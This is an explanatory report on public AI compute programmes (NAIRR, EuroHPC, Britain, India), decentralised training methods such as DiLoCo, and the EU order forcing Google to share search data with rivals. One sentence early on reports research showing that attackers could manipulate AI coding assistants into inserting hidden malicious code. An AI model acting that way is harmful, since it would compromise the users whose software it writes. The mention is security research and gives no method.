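NAIRR has been running as a pilot since January 2024. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that by April 2025 it had received more than 600 requests and approved 350, or at most 58%. Some of the others were probably still under review, so these figures don't give a rejection rate. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

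NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes varied projects, including a model that identifies crop pests, trained on 134 million captioned images, and another that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. NSF says many teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without NAIRR. That seems likely, but a list of successful projects can't show how many would have found computing time elsewhere. Comparing teams that NAIRR narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would be a better test.

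About half of the pilot's approved projects relied on companies to some extent. At the end of March 2025, 172 projects were using resources from industry and 266 were using resources from federal agencies, with some using both. Antypas considers the partnership a great advantage because it gives researchers a much wider choice than public machines alone.

The donations can also stop. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud services as "on pause", leaving Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park as the cloud providers. Voltage Park, a neocloud, announced a pledge of a million H100-hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). The pledge is generous for a small company and equals about 114 chips running for a year.

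Public computing capacity is also lost when machines are retired. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the NAIRR pilot's capacity was equivalent to around 5,000 H100s. Summit, an ageing government supercomputer due to close that October, supplied 87.5% of it, and the remaining machines were equivalent to only about 600 H100s. NAIRR has since added newer machines. Dahan and colleagues' list includes 1,360 H100-class chips at five computing centres that also serve other researchers.

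### An operations centre that buys no chips

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a national portal, train and support users, coordinate the suppliers, and gradually take over the NAIRR pilot's work. The money won't pay for more compute, because *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) prohibits spending the award on buying or operating machines for researchers' projects. It also bars the centre from running competitions to select and fund new resources.

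There is a good case for spending on staff, since Antypas found that connecting suppliers and users took constant effort. But a better portal can't shorten the queue much if the machines are full. New capacity has to come from other NSF programmes, other agencies or companies.

NAIRR is much smaller than its designers intended. In 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress provided $30 million for fiscal 2026, according to the University of Colorado. The CREATE AI Act, which the House Science Committee had approved by June 2026, would make NAIRR permanent. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that NSF will have to take money from other programmes if Congress doesn't fund NAIRR, and that private donations are unlikely to make up the difference.

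NSF has applied the same division of costs to its planned state and regional AI hubs. The universities, companies, charities and local governments in each hub must pay for all the new computing, and NSF will pay for coordination and training.

### Programmes in Europe, India and the American states

EuroHPC had selected 19 *AI factories* by October 2025. Each combines a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and start-ups use it. Small companies pay nothing and can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours to experiment, or up to 50,000 through a fast lane, usually within days. Larger requests go through a fuller review. The biggest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC's four largest systems together had roughly 35,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

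The EU also plans up to five *AI gigafactories* with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private consortia would build and run them. The EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, the host governments would pay at least as much, and investors would pay the rest. Companies and governments had submitted 76 preliminary proposals by June 2025. Because private investors would pay for most of the equipment, the gigafactories would have to sell much of their capacity commercially, making them less of a public resource than the AI factories.

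Britain's AI Research Resource offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and Zenith, a newer supercomputer, according to UKRI, the public research funder. They must use the time within three months, which is equivalent to running about five GPUs continuously. Established teams from universities or industry can apply for 50,000 to 150,000 hours over six months. Registered British businesses can apply through a separate route, where officials review applications every week and aim to give access within two weeks. As a sensible check on exaggerated requests, UKRI holds back the full allocation for some larger awards until the team has shown that its project works and can scale.

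British funding for public compute has been less reliable than the process for applying to use it. In 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project the following year with up to £750 million.

India had more than 38,000 chips of various kinds in its subsidised scheme by late 2025, at a typical price of about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. It has given a few companies very large allocations to build Indian models. One start-up, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s for six months, which is almost 18 million GPU-hours, or about 120 times Britain's 150,000-hour maximum. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in 2026. Concentrating chips in a few companies makes a competitive model more likely, but officials have to guess which start-up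 will succeed.

A 2025 California law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud that the University of California would host if possible. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the law didn't provide money to build the cloud. New York already has a shared computer in Buffalo, which a group of universities called Empire AI has run since 2024 with funding from the state and private donors.

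### The scale of public and private compute

Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 septillion calculations to train, and GPT-6 Astra took 940 septillion. The table below shows how long different owners would need to train each model if they used all their chips only for that model and the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
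| NAIRR's H100-class chips | 1,360 | 0.08% | 83 days | 37 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.3% | 21 days | 9 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 1.4% | 5 days | 2 years |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% | 1.6 hours | 11 days |

The NAIRR row is an optimistic estimate, because the chips are spread across five sites and ordinary training methods need them close together. Counting NAIRR's older chips would add perhaps 400 H100-equivalents. The United States owns far larger machines outside NAIRR, but the most powerful, El Capitan, is used mainly for nuclear weapons work. OpenAI's capacity could supply the 50,000 GPU-hours in the sample request in less than two minutes.

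The budgets differ just as widely. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or around $108 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the operations centre's five-year budget of $35 million in about eight hours. Even if NSF had let the centre spend all of it renting H100s at $3 an hour, the centre could have kept only about 270 running for five years. NSF's entire budget for fiscal 2026, which funds research in every field from astronomy to sociology, was $8.75 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute that quarter.

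These comparisons don't show that small programmes are useless, because a frontier developer spends much of its compute serving customers, which a university doesn't have to do.

### Independent research

Public compute serves research better than it serves its other aims. Many useful experiments on open-weight models take only a few thousand GPU-hours. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses NAIRR resources, will let researchers inspect and alter the internal calculations of very large models. Commercial services rarely allow this with closed models.

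Donated resources are less suitable for studying the donors. A researcher who wants free credits to look for faults in a company's model has to apply through a process in which that company takes part. Publicly owned machines avoid this problem for open models, but not for closed ones, which run only on computers that their developers approve. Buying access with public money would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill, although the company could still refuse to sell.

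Large experiments remain difficult. Antypas suggests that researchers may need to form consortia for the biggest projects, as physicists do to share particle accelerators. That would mean funding fewer projects, which a programme that reports its success by counting research teams might be reluctant to do.

### New commercial rivals

Free compute can help a start-up test an idea before it has investors. Britain and the EU both allow this, and NSF counts start-ups and small businesses among NAIRR's users. NAIRR requires results to be open, so it suits a company that plans to release its model and earn money from services, but is a poor choice for one whose main asset would be a secret model.

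Subsidy law also limits how much public compute a company can receive. Under the simplest exemption in British law, a company can receive up to £315,000 of public support over about three years. If a GPU-hour is worth £2, an award of 150,000 hours uses almost all of that. Larger subsidies are possible but must meet stricter tests, meant to stop governments from giving favoured companies an unfair advantage.

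The biggest obstacle is that a successful model needs more compute every month to serve its customers after training, while public awards usually last between three months and a year. The start-up then has to rent from a commercial cloud, possibly one that sells a competing model. Public compute can therefore get more companies started without making them independent of the large owners. India's scheme lasts longer in principle, because a start-up can keep buying at the subsidised price, but the cost to the government rises with the company's success.

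### A public option at the frontier

A *public option* is a service, such as a public university, that the state offers alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman include it among their remedies for concentration in AI. Customers who dislike a private provider's prices or terms can switch to the public service, and the threat of losing them may lead the provider to improve its terms for everyone else. But this works only if the public service has enough capacity to serve them. NAIRR's H100-class chips make up less than 0.01% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, too few to force any cloud company to lower its prices.

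Training a good model is more achievable than the gap in budgets suggests. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer. By the formula given earlier, training it took about 6.3 septillion calculations, slightly more than Kimi K2.5, which came out a few months later. But Kimi was a much better model. The Swiss team had enough compute for the final training run, so the difference in quality probably came from the model's design, its later training and earlier experiments. Such experiments also need a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

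A state that wanted to lead in AI would need a budget like a frontier developer's. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while the EU planned to mobilise €20 billion for all its gigafactories over several years. If all five gigafactories opened with chips about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, they would have 1.15 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using in December 2025. The leading companies will have several times more by the time they open. A rich government could afford to compete, but it would have to give up a lot of other spending, and no current programme is near that scale. A public model that stays several months behind the best is a more realistic goal, and it would be enough for many public services.

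### Public money and the same suppliers

Critics object that public compute enriches the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. In 2021 two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, warned that NAIRR could entrench large technology companies if it rented their clouds. Publicly owned machines avoid the need to rent from cloud companies, but they still depend on chipmakers. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and all of NAIRR's H100-class systems use Nvidia chips, and students who learn to program on them learn Nvidia's software.

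In a shortage, vouchers can also raise the price of compute without adding to the supply. Suppose a country's clouds have 100 million chip-hours to rent in a year, and customers spend $300 million on them, or $3 an hour. The government then gives start-ups $30 million in vouchers. If the clouds can't add chips that year and other customers still spend $300 million, the price rises to $3.30. The start-ups get 9.1 million hours that other customers would have used, and the cloud owners' revenue rises by the full $30 million. Over several years, higher prices should encourage more supply, if factories can make the chips.

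Governments can reduce these effects by changing how they buy compute. NAIRR offers processors from Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel as well as Nvidia, and EuroHPC's Finnish supercomputer, LUMI, runs on AMD chips. Large public orders help smaller chipmakers improve their software, although researchers may lose time to bugs. India's tender makes suppliers match the lowest price. A government could also refuse to buy from a cloud company that won't serve rival developers on equal terms, which would enforce a non-discrimination duty by contract. This would work best where the government is a large customer, so small countries would probably have to buy together.

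Public ownership also gives the funder power over what people study. The Trump administration has kept NAIRR as a priority while cancelling hundreds of other NSF grants on subjects such as diversity and environmental justice, according to FedScoop. A future administration could favour or exclude AI projects in the same way by changing NAIRR's focus areas. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats NAIRR and EuroHPC as shared compute and applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing common resources. One of these principles is that most of the people affected by the rules can help change them. NAIRR's operations centre will set up a user forum with an elected chair and board, but NSF and other agencies will still set the programme's goals. Separate national, state and university machines give a rejected researcher somewhere else to apply,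 and facilities that several countries govern jointly could further reduce any one government's control.

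## Training one model on scattered computers

Universities, small companies and individuals who each own a few chips could train a much larger model together than any of them could alone. Putting all the chips in one building is expensive and gives whoever controls the building control over the chips. Several groups have therefore tried to train a single model on computers that stay with their owners and communicate over the internet.

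### Why the chips normally sit together

Developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and feed each copy different text. In each step, every group calculates how it would change the parameters. The groups then share these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. No group can start the next step until the average is ready, so one slow connection delays all the groups.

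At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes to a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If each step takes 20 seconds of calculation, the chips are busy for 20 seconds out of every 180, or 11% of the time. Links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second, so the same exchange takes a second or two at most.

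Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days and the whole training run 5,000 years.

Interruptions are another problem. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though a single company managed the machines. Using volunteers' computers adds another source of interruptions, because volunteers can switch them off whenever they like.

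### Local steps and an averaged update

The best-known solution comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. (The name is short for "distributed low-communication".) One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site i trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others, and ends up with parameters θᵢ.
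3. The sites share their total changes and average them. With k sites, the average is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
4. An *outer optimiser* uses Δ to update θ, and every site starts the next round from the new θ.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and three sites finish with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, which average 0.06, so the simplest outer update moves the parameter to 0.44. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which speeds up learning when successive rounds move the parameter in the same direction.

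With H = 500, the sites in the 10-billion-parameter example calculate for 10,000 seconds and then spend 160 seconds on the exchange. Traffic falls 500-fold, and the chips are busy 98% of the time.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million parameters at eight simulated sites. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from conventional training with the same data and compute. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters, so the result was weak evidence of how the method would perform on models of useful size.

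Averaging takes roughly twice the traffic calculated above, because each site has to receive the result as well as send its changes. Memory, which that calculation leaves out, is a harder limit. Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes per parameter, mostly for records that the training program uses to choose the size of each change. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 160 gigabytes at every site, twice the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

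Copies that train separately also drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern held, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single cluster to train an equally good model. This estimate is less encouraging than the original DiLoCo result, and probably a better guide to large runs.

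### Compressing the updates and splitting the model

Sites can also send less in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. For their model of 72 billion parameters, an update shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each site stores the changes it left out and adds them to later rounds, so small changes are eventually sent if they keep building up in the same direction.

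Compression doesn't solve the memory problem, because every site still holds a whole copy of the model. Pluralis, a research company, splits the model instead. Its Agora system divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive stages, and each device held only one. Coordinating programs passed each piece of text through the stages in order and compressed the signal between stages about 100-fold. Devices working on the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters with one another every 20 steps, so averaging all of them took 400 steps.

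Splitting a model into stages lets gaming cards take part in training. It also works better for larger models, since doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation in each. But adding stages lengthens the route every piece of text has to travel.

### The largest public runs

The table estimates the training compute of four public runs with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column shows how many times more compute GPT-6 Astra used.

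| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Calculations (septillion) | GPT-6 Astra's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | 0.06 | 16,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 0.29 | 3,300 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | 0.48 | 2,000 |
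| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, plus Pluralis's own | 0.026 | 36,000 |

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were working 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. These percentages don't include the loss from slower learning. Pluralis-8B can be compared more directly with a single cluster. Relative to the rated power of its chips, it processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a conventional H100 system. Its prediction error was only slightly higher than that of a centralised run, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days.

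Covenant-72B is also the first of these models to score respectably on general knowledge. It got 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text but dates from 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that scattered training could shift power from single companies to federations, but only if it catches up with the frontier, where developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Covenant-72B used about 160 Nvidia B200s, equal to roughly 360 H100s, or less than a tenth of Britain's Isambard-AI.

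The gap to the best open models is smaller. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Scattered computers may be better suited to a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and software scores the answers. Contributors can generate the attempts separately and send back text, which takes little bandwidth. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. But it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster, which suggests that it still found this more practical.

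### How far it could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger scattered runs, and that the main difficulty is finding enough chips. The compute used in the largest scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up in five and a half years.

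Epoch AI examined whether that is realistic by looking at two large networks of scattered computers. At their peak, volunteers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, supplied enough computing power for about 21 septillion calculations in 100 days. That is enough to train Kimi K2.5 three times, but only about 2% of what GPT-6 Astra took. Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3,000 septillion calculations, more than three times GPT-6 Astra's. But Bitcoin pays its participants billions of dollars a year, and a training network would need a similar source of income to attract as much equipment.

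Epoch AI therefore doubts that scattered runs will reach the frontier this decade. Later evidence supports this view, because Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, but that run was a systems test on only 62 billion tokens.

### Federated learning

DiLoCo is a variant of *federated learning*, a technique for training a shared model on data that can't leave its holders. In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues used federated learning to predict which Covid-19 patients at 20 institutions would need oxygen. A coordinator sent each institution the current model, the institution trained it on its own records, and the coordinator collected and averaged the changes. On average, the shared model scored 16% better than models that the institutions trained on their own records alone.

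Because the raw records never leave the hospitals, the coordinator can't sell them or use them for something else, and a thief who breaks into its servers won't find them. Each hospital can also refuse to take part in future rounds.

The changes can still reveal private information. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and sentences from gradients alone. Reconstruction is harder when each update reflects many records and many local steps, but hospitals that need a firm guarantee of privacy have to add other protections.

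*Secure aggregation* hides each participant's update from the coordinator. Suppose two hospitals want to report changes of 3 and 5, and agree on a secret random number, 40. One adds it and sends 43, while the other subtracts it and sends −35. The coordinator learns that the total is 8 but not who contributed what, so it also can't tell whether one hospital sent a harmful update. The finished model may still memorise a patient's details and repeat them. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by limiting how much any one record can affect the result and adding random noise, but this makes the model less accurate.

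Federated learning doesn't determine who owns the model either. Google has used it since 2017 to improve its phone keyboard, and keeps the improved product. A company can benefit from its users' data without collecting it, so the technique can protect privacy while leaving the data feedback loop intact.

### Who admits members, checks their work and owns the result

Someone has to decide who can join a training network. Anyone with a suitable computer could apply to join Pluralis-8B, but a single program called the Authorizer admitted machines, checked their software and assigned them to stages. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the parameters, and Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. Early in the run, its *Agora* dashboard showed Pluralis operating 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. Pluralis had good engineering reasons for keeping this control, since an unreliable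 machine could spoil the averaging for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say they want to remove the central coordination eventually.

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs, which cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy. Since strangers could submit anything, a validator tested the model on a little text before and after applying a participant's update. If the update improved the model more on other text than on the text assigned to that participant, it got a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The validator then chose up to 20 updates for each round. It ran these tests on only a sample of participants, so the scheme discourages cheating but can't rule it out.

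Whoever writes the scoring rules or controls the payments has considerable power over such a network. Covenant AI ran its training on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors in its own token, until it left in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three-person group that manages network upgrades and of cutting off Covenant AI's rewards.

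Steeves denied that he could suspend rewards (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He said he had sold some tokens tied to Covenant AI's projects, and that this affected the projects' rewards just as anyone's trades would. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades. Even by his account, a large investor's trades can affect what a project receives.

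Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes programs on a blockchain that coordinate training "with no human intermediary". But Nous still chose which models to train, and only approved participants could join the Consilience training run. The Ostrom principles that Garrido-Merchán applies to AI also call for monitors who answer to the users of a resource, and for cheap, quick ways to settle disputes. Automating the rules provides neither accountable monitors nor a way to settle disputes if contributors have no say in the rules.

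Ownership of the weights may matter most in the long run. Covenant AI released its model under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. Pluralis wants a model that exists only in pieces across the network, so that nobody can take a full copy and contributors can share the income from its use. That income could help make open models less dependent on rich companies, which is one of the founder's goals. However, a contributor who disagrees with how the network is run couldn't leave with a working model. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's own machines also saved copies of the stages, so the company could probably have assembled the whole model.

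### Scattered chips and concentrated owners

A single company can own all the sites used in distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from hyperscalers that link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how a large developer could get around the limits of any one local power grid by spreading a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Companies of that size can pay for dedicated fibre-optic cables and need only a few sites, so they would lose much less efficiency than volunteers. Research into distributed training could therefore widen their lead.

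The community networks also rely on familiar suppliers. Training Covenant-72B required Nvidia chips and used storage from Cloudflare, an American internet company, to exchange updates. Pluralis says its runs include machines rented from major cloud providers. DiLoCo could reduce the dependence on Nvidia, because different sites can use different kinds of chips, but Covenant-72B's training didn't use this option.

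One rich donor can still provide more computing power than many recruited contributors. In September 2026 Open Athena, which supports open AI research, started training a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing time. Training the model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 septillion calculations, five times as many as Covenant-72B needed. The researchers publish their code and training logs, but their next model may depend on another gift.

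Scattered training looks most useful for institutions that already have chips and trust one another. NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips are spread across five centres that are too far apart for ordinary training. With DiLoCo, the centres could train one model together, using perhaps a third more compute than a single cluster would need, if each had enough memory. Every centre would hold a complete copy of the weights, so no coordinator could take the model from the others. A centre that left could continue training, but only with its own chips. Such networks would also make large training runs harder for regulators to detect.

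## Orders to share data with rivals

A newcomer with enough chips still lacks the user records that drive an established company's data feedback loop. A government can reduce this advantage by ordering the company to give copies of the records to its rivals. The European Union and a US court have both issued such orders for Google Search.

The orders matter to AI developers because chatbots often search the web before they answer. This step, called *grounding*, gives the model up-to-date pages to work from. A chatbot with a weak search system may base its answers on the wrong pages, even if its model is good.

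### What a search log contains

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the European Commission paid to help design its order, describes one of his own searches in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. He typed "grand prix", spent less than two seconds on the results page, and changed the query to "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He looked at a chess.com page for 1.5 seconds and a Reddit page for 37.8 seconds, then opened a video and didn't come back. Google could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess, that the chess.com page is less useful than it looks, and that videos suit the topic.

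EU law covers four kinds of search data. *Query data* is what the person typed, and details such as the language and type of device. *Ranking data* gives each result's position on the page. *View data* shows which results the person saw, and *click data* shows what they opened or did next. A result that many people see but few open is probably ranked in the wrong place.

Search engines use these records to decide which pages to collect, work out what people mean, and put the most useful results first. Any search engine can answer a common query, such as the capital of Switzerland, without Google's records. Rare searches are harder, and about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new to it. In the American case, the court found that people enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices, according to PPC Land's *Searches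 with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. Even if the rivals pooled their records, they would have only about a ninth as many as Google.

### Google's first dataset

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must first anonymise any personal data about users.

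Google began licensing a European dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. It released the data once a quarter, after a one-quarter delay, so the records were on average 4.5 months old when rivals received them. Each row gave a query, country, device type and result, with the result's views, clicks and average rank. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes two thresholds that Google used to protect privacy. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It then gave the figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country on the same type of device.

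In an invented log of 1,000 searches, each by a different signed-in user, ten common queries account for 60 searches each, and the other 400 searches are all unique. The 30-user threshold removes 400 of the 410 different queries, or 98%, but only 40% of the searches. A dataset can therefore include most searches but hardly any of the variety that rivals need.

The five-viewer threshold removes more data. Suppose a small repair shop appears on the second page of results for "second-hand bikes ghent", one of the common queries, and only four signed-in phone users in Belgium see it there. Google would leave out the shop's rank, views and clicks. A rival needs this data more than it needs the figures for the best-known dealers, because its own crawler has probably missed the shop.

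The real dataset left out about as much as the invented one. The Commission found that Google was removing between 90% and 100% of unique queries. An outside proposal that PPC Land cites put the loss at more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of total searches. Few rivals wanted the remaining data. Desfontaines calls it "all but useless" for improving a search engine.

### What the Commission ordered

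After two years of talks with Google, the European Commission adopted a binding decision on 16 July 2026 that specifies how the company must comply. The decision requires Google to start sharing data in January 2027 but does not accuse it of breaking the law or impose a fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Rivals will get daily records instead of quarterly totals, though each search must be at least seven days old when they receive it. The records will give the searcher's location as a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, whereas the old dataset gave only the country. They will also show how long people spent on a result, in broad time intervals.

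Google has to anonymise the records in five steps:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link one search to another by the same person.
2. It deletes any query containing a word, name, address or number that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year.
3. It deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language. For English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
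4. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, language and broad type of device. If they don't, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small it deletes the record.
5. It links up to three searches in which somebody was clearly refining a query, for instance by adding "attack" to "grand prix".

The table applies the old and new rules to five invented searches, assuming that every searcher belongs to a large enough group.

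| Search | Signed-in users who typed it | Google's first dataset | July 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather tomorrow | 2,000,000 | Kept | Kept |
| second-hand bikes ghent | 240 | Kept | Kept |
| rabbit sneezes after eating fennel | 12 | Deleted | Kept |
| parcel 7Q4482910 | 1 | Deleted | Deleted (rare number) |
| An 80-character question in common words | 1 | Deleted | Deleted (too long) |

The rabbit search stays in the shared data because the new rules test each word separately, and plenty of people search for rabbits or for fennel. This should restore many of the rare searches that rivals wanted. Rivals still won't see anyone's full search history, which Google can use, often to work out what a person meant.

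The law requires Google to hide only the identity of the person who searches. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the example of a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, where Google can leave Mbappé's name in the data. The shared data therefore still contains personal information about other people, and the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, applies to every company that receives it.

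### Who can get the data and what it costs

To qualify, a search engine must have served EU users for at least two years, or be younger than that and have raised more than €50 million. It must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. Google can turn away companies under EU sanctions, or companies controlled by a foreign state in a way that poses a serious security or privacy risk.

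Chatbots that search the web also qualify, although Google tried to exclude them. They can use the data to find and rank pages, but not to train general-purpose models. OpenAI, for example, could use it to choose which pages ChatGPT reads before answering, but not to train the GPT model that writes the answer. The order doesn't give Google or anyone else access to ChatGPT's own records, even though ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land.

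Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, and may not copy it elsewhere, combine it with other datasets or try to identify anyone. They must delete it after 13 months and check that models trained on it don't reproduce identifiable records. An independent auditor must approve a company's safeguards before it receives any data, then inspect them again within six months and every year after that. Each company can have access for up to five years.

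These conditions keep out companies that set up a sham search engine to get the data, but they may also keep out promising newcomers. A new search engine needs 50,000 users before it can get the data that would help it attract users. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* also objects to Google judging whether a foreign state controls an applicant, which governments normally assess with help from intelligence services. Google also has an interest in the outcome.

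The Commission based the price of the data on what it costs Google to share it. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value to the buyer. Google can recover what it spends on preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital used, up to its average cost of capital. It can't charge for running a search engine that people want to use, except in unusual circumstances. It may add a margin for very large recipients, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

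In an invented example, Google spends €10 million to set up the system and €4 million a year to run it. Five companies sign up at the start and split these costs equally. Each pays €2 million once and €800,000 a year, or €6 million over five years, not counting its own connection costs or Google's return on capital. That comes to €120 per user for a search engine with 50,000 users, and less than four cents per user for ChatGPT. Even a price close to cost could therefore be too high for the smallest companies that qualify. If three of the five left, the other two would each pay €2 million a year.

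A low price also gives Google less reason to share. A company that earns a large royalty wants more customers, but Google will earn almost nothing from this data while helping its competitors. Wolters Kluwer argues that Google will be tempted to delay access or make the data less useful, rather than overcharge. The order lets rivals test samples before they buy, which should expose bad data. But it doesn't give them temporary access during a price dispute, so Google may gain from a slow argument about its costs.

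### Whether the searchers stay anonymous

In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records with the users' names removed, and journalists identified some of the users by reading their searches in sequence. The Commission's method makes this much harder, because recipients never see more than three linked searches. But a single search can still identify someone. "Beekeeper losing custody of twins" contains only common words and would pass all the tests, but a neighbour might guess who typed it. Wolters Kluwer points out this weakness in general terms. It is difficult to remove, because the unusual details that can identify a person also make searches like the rabbit one valuable to rivals.

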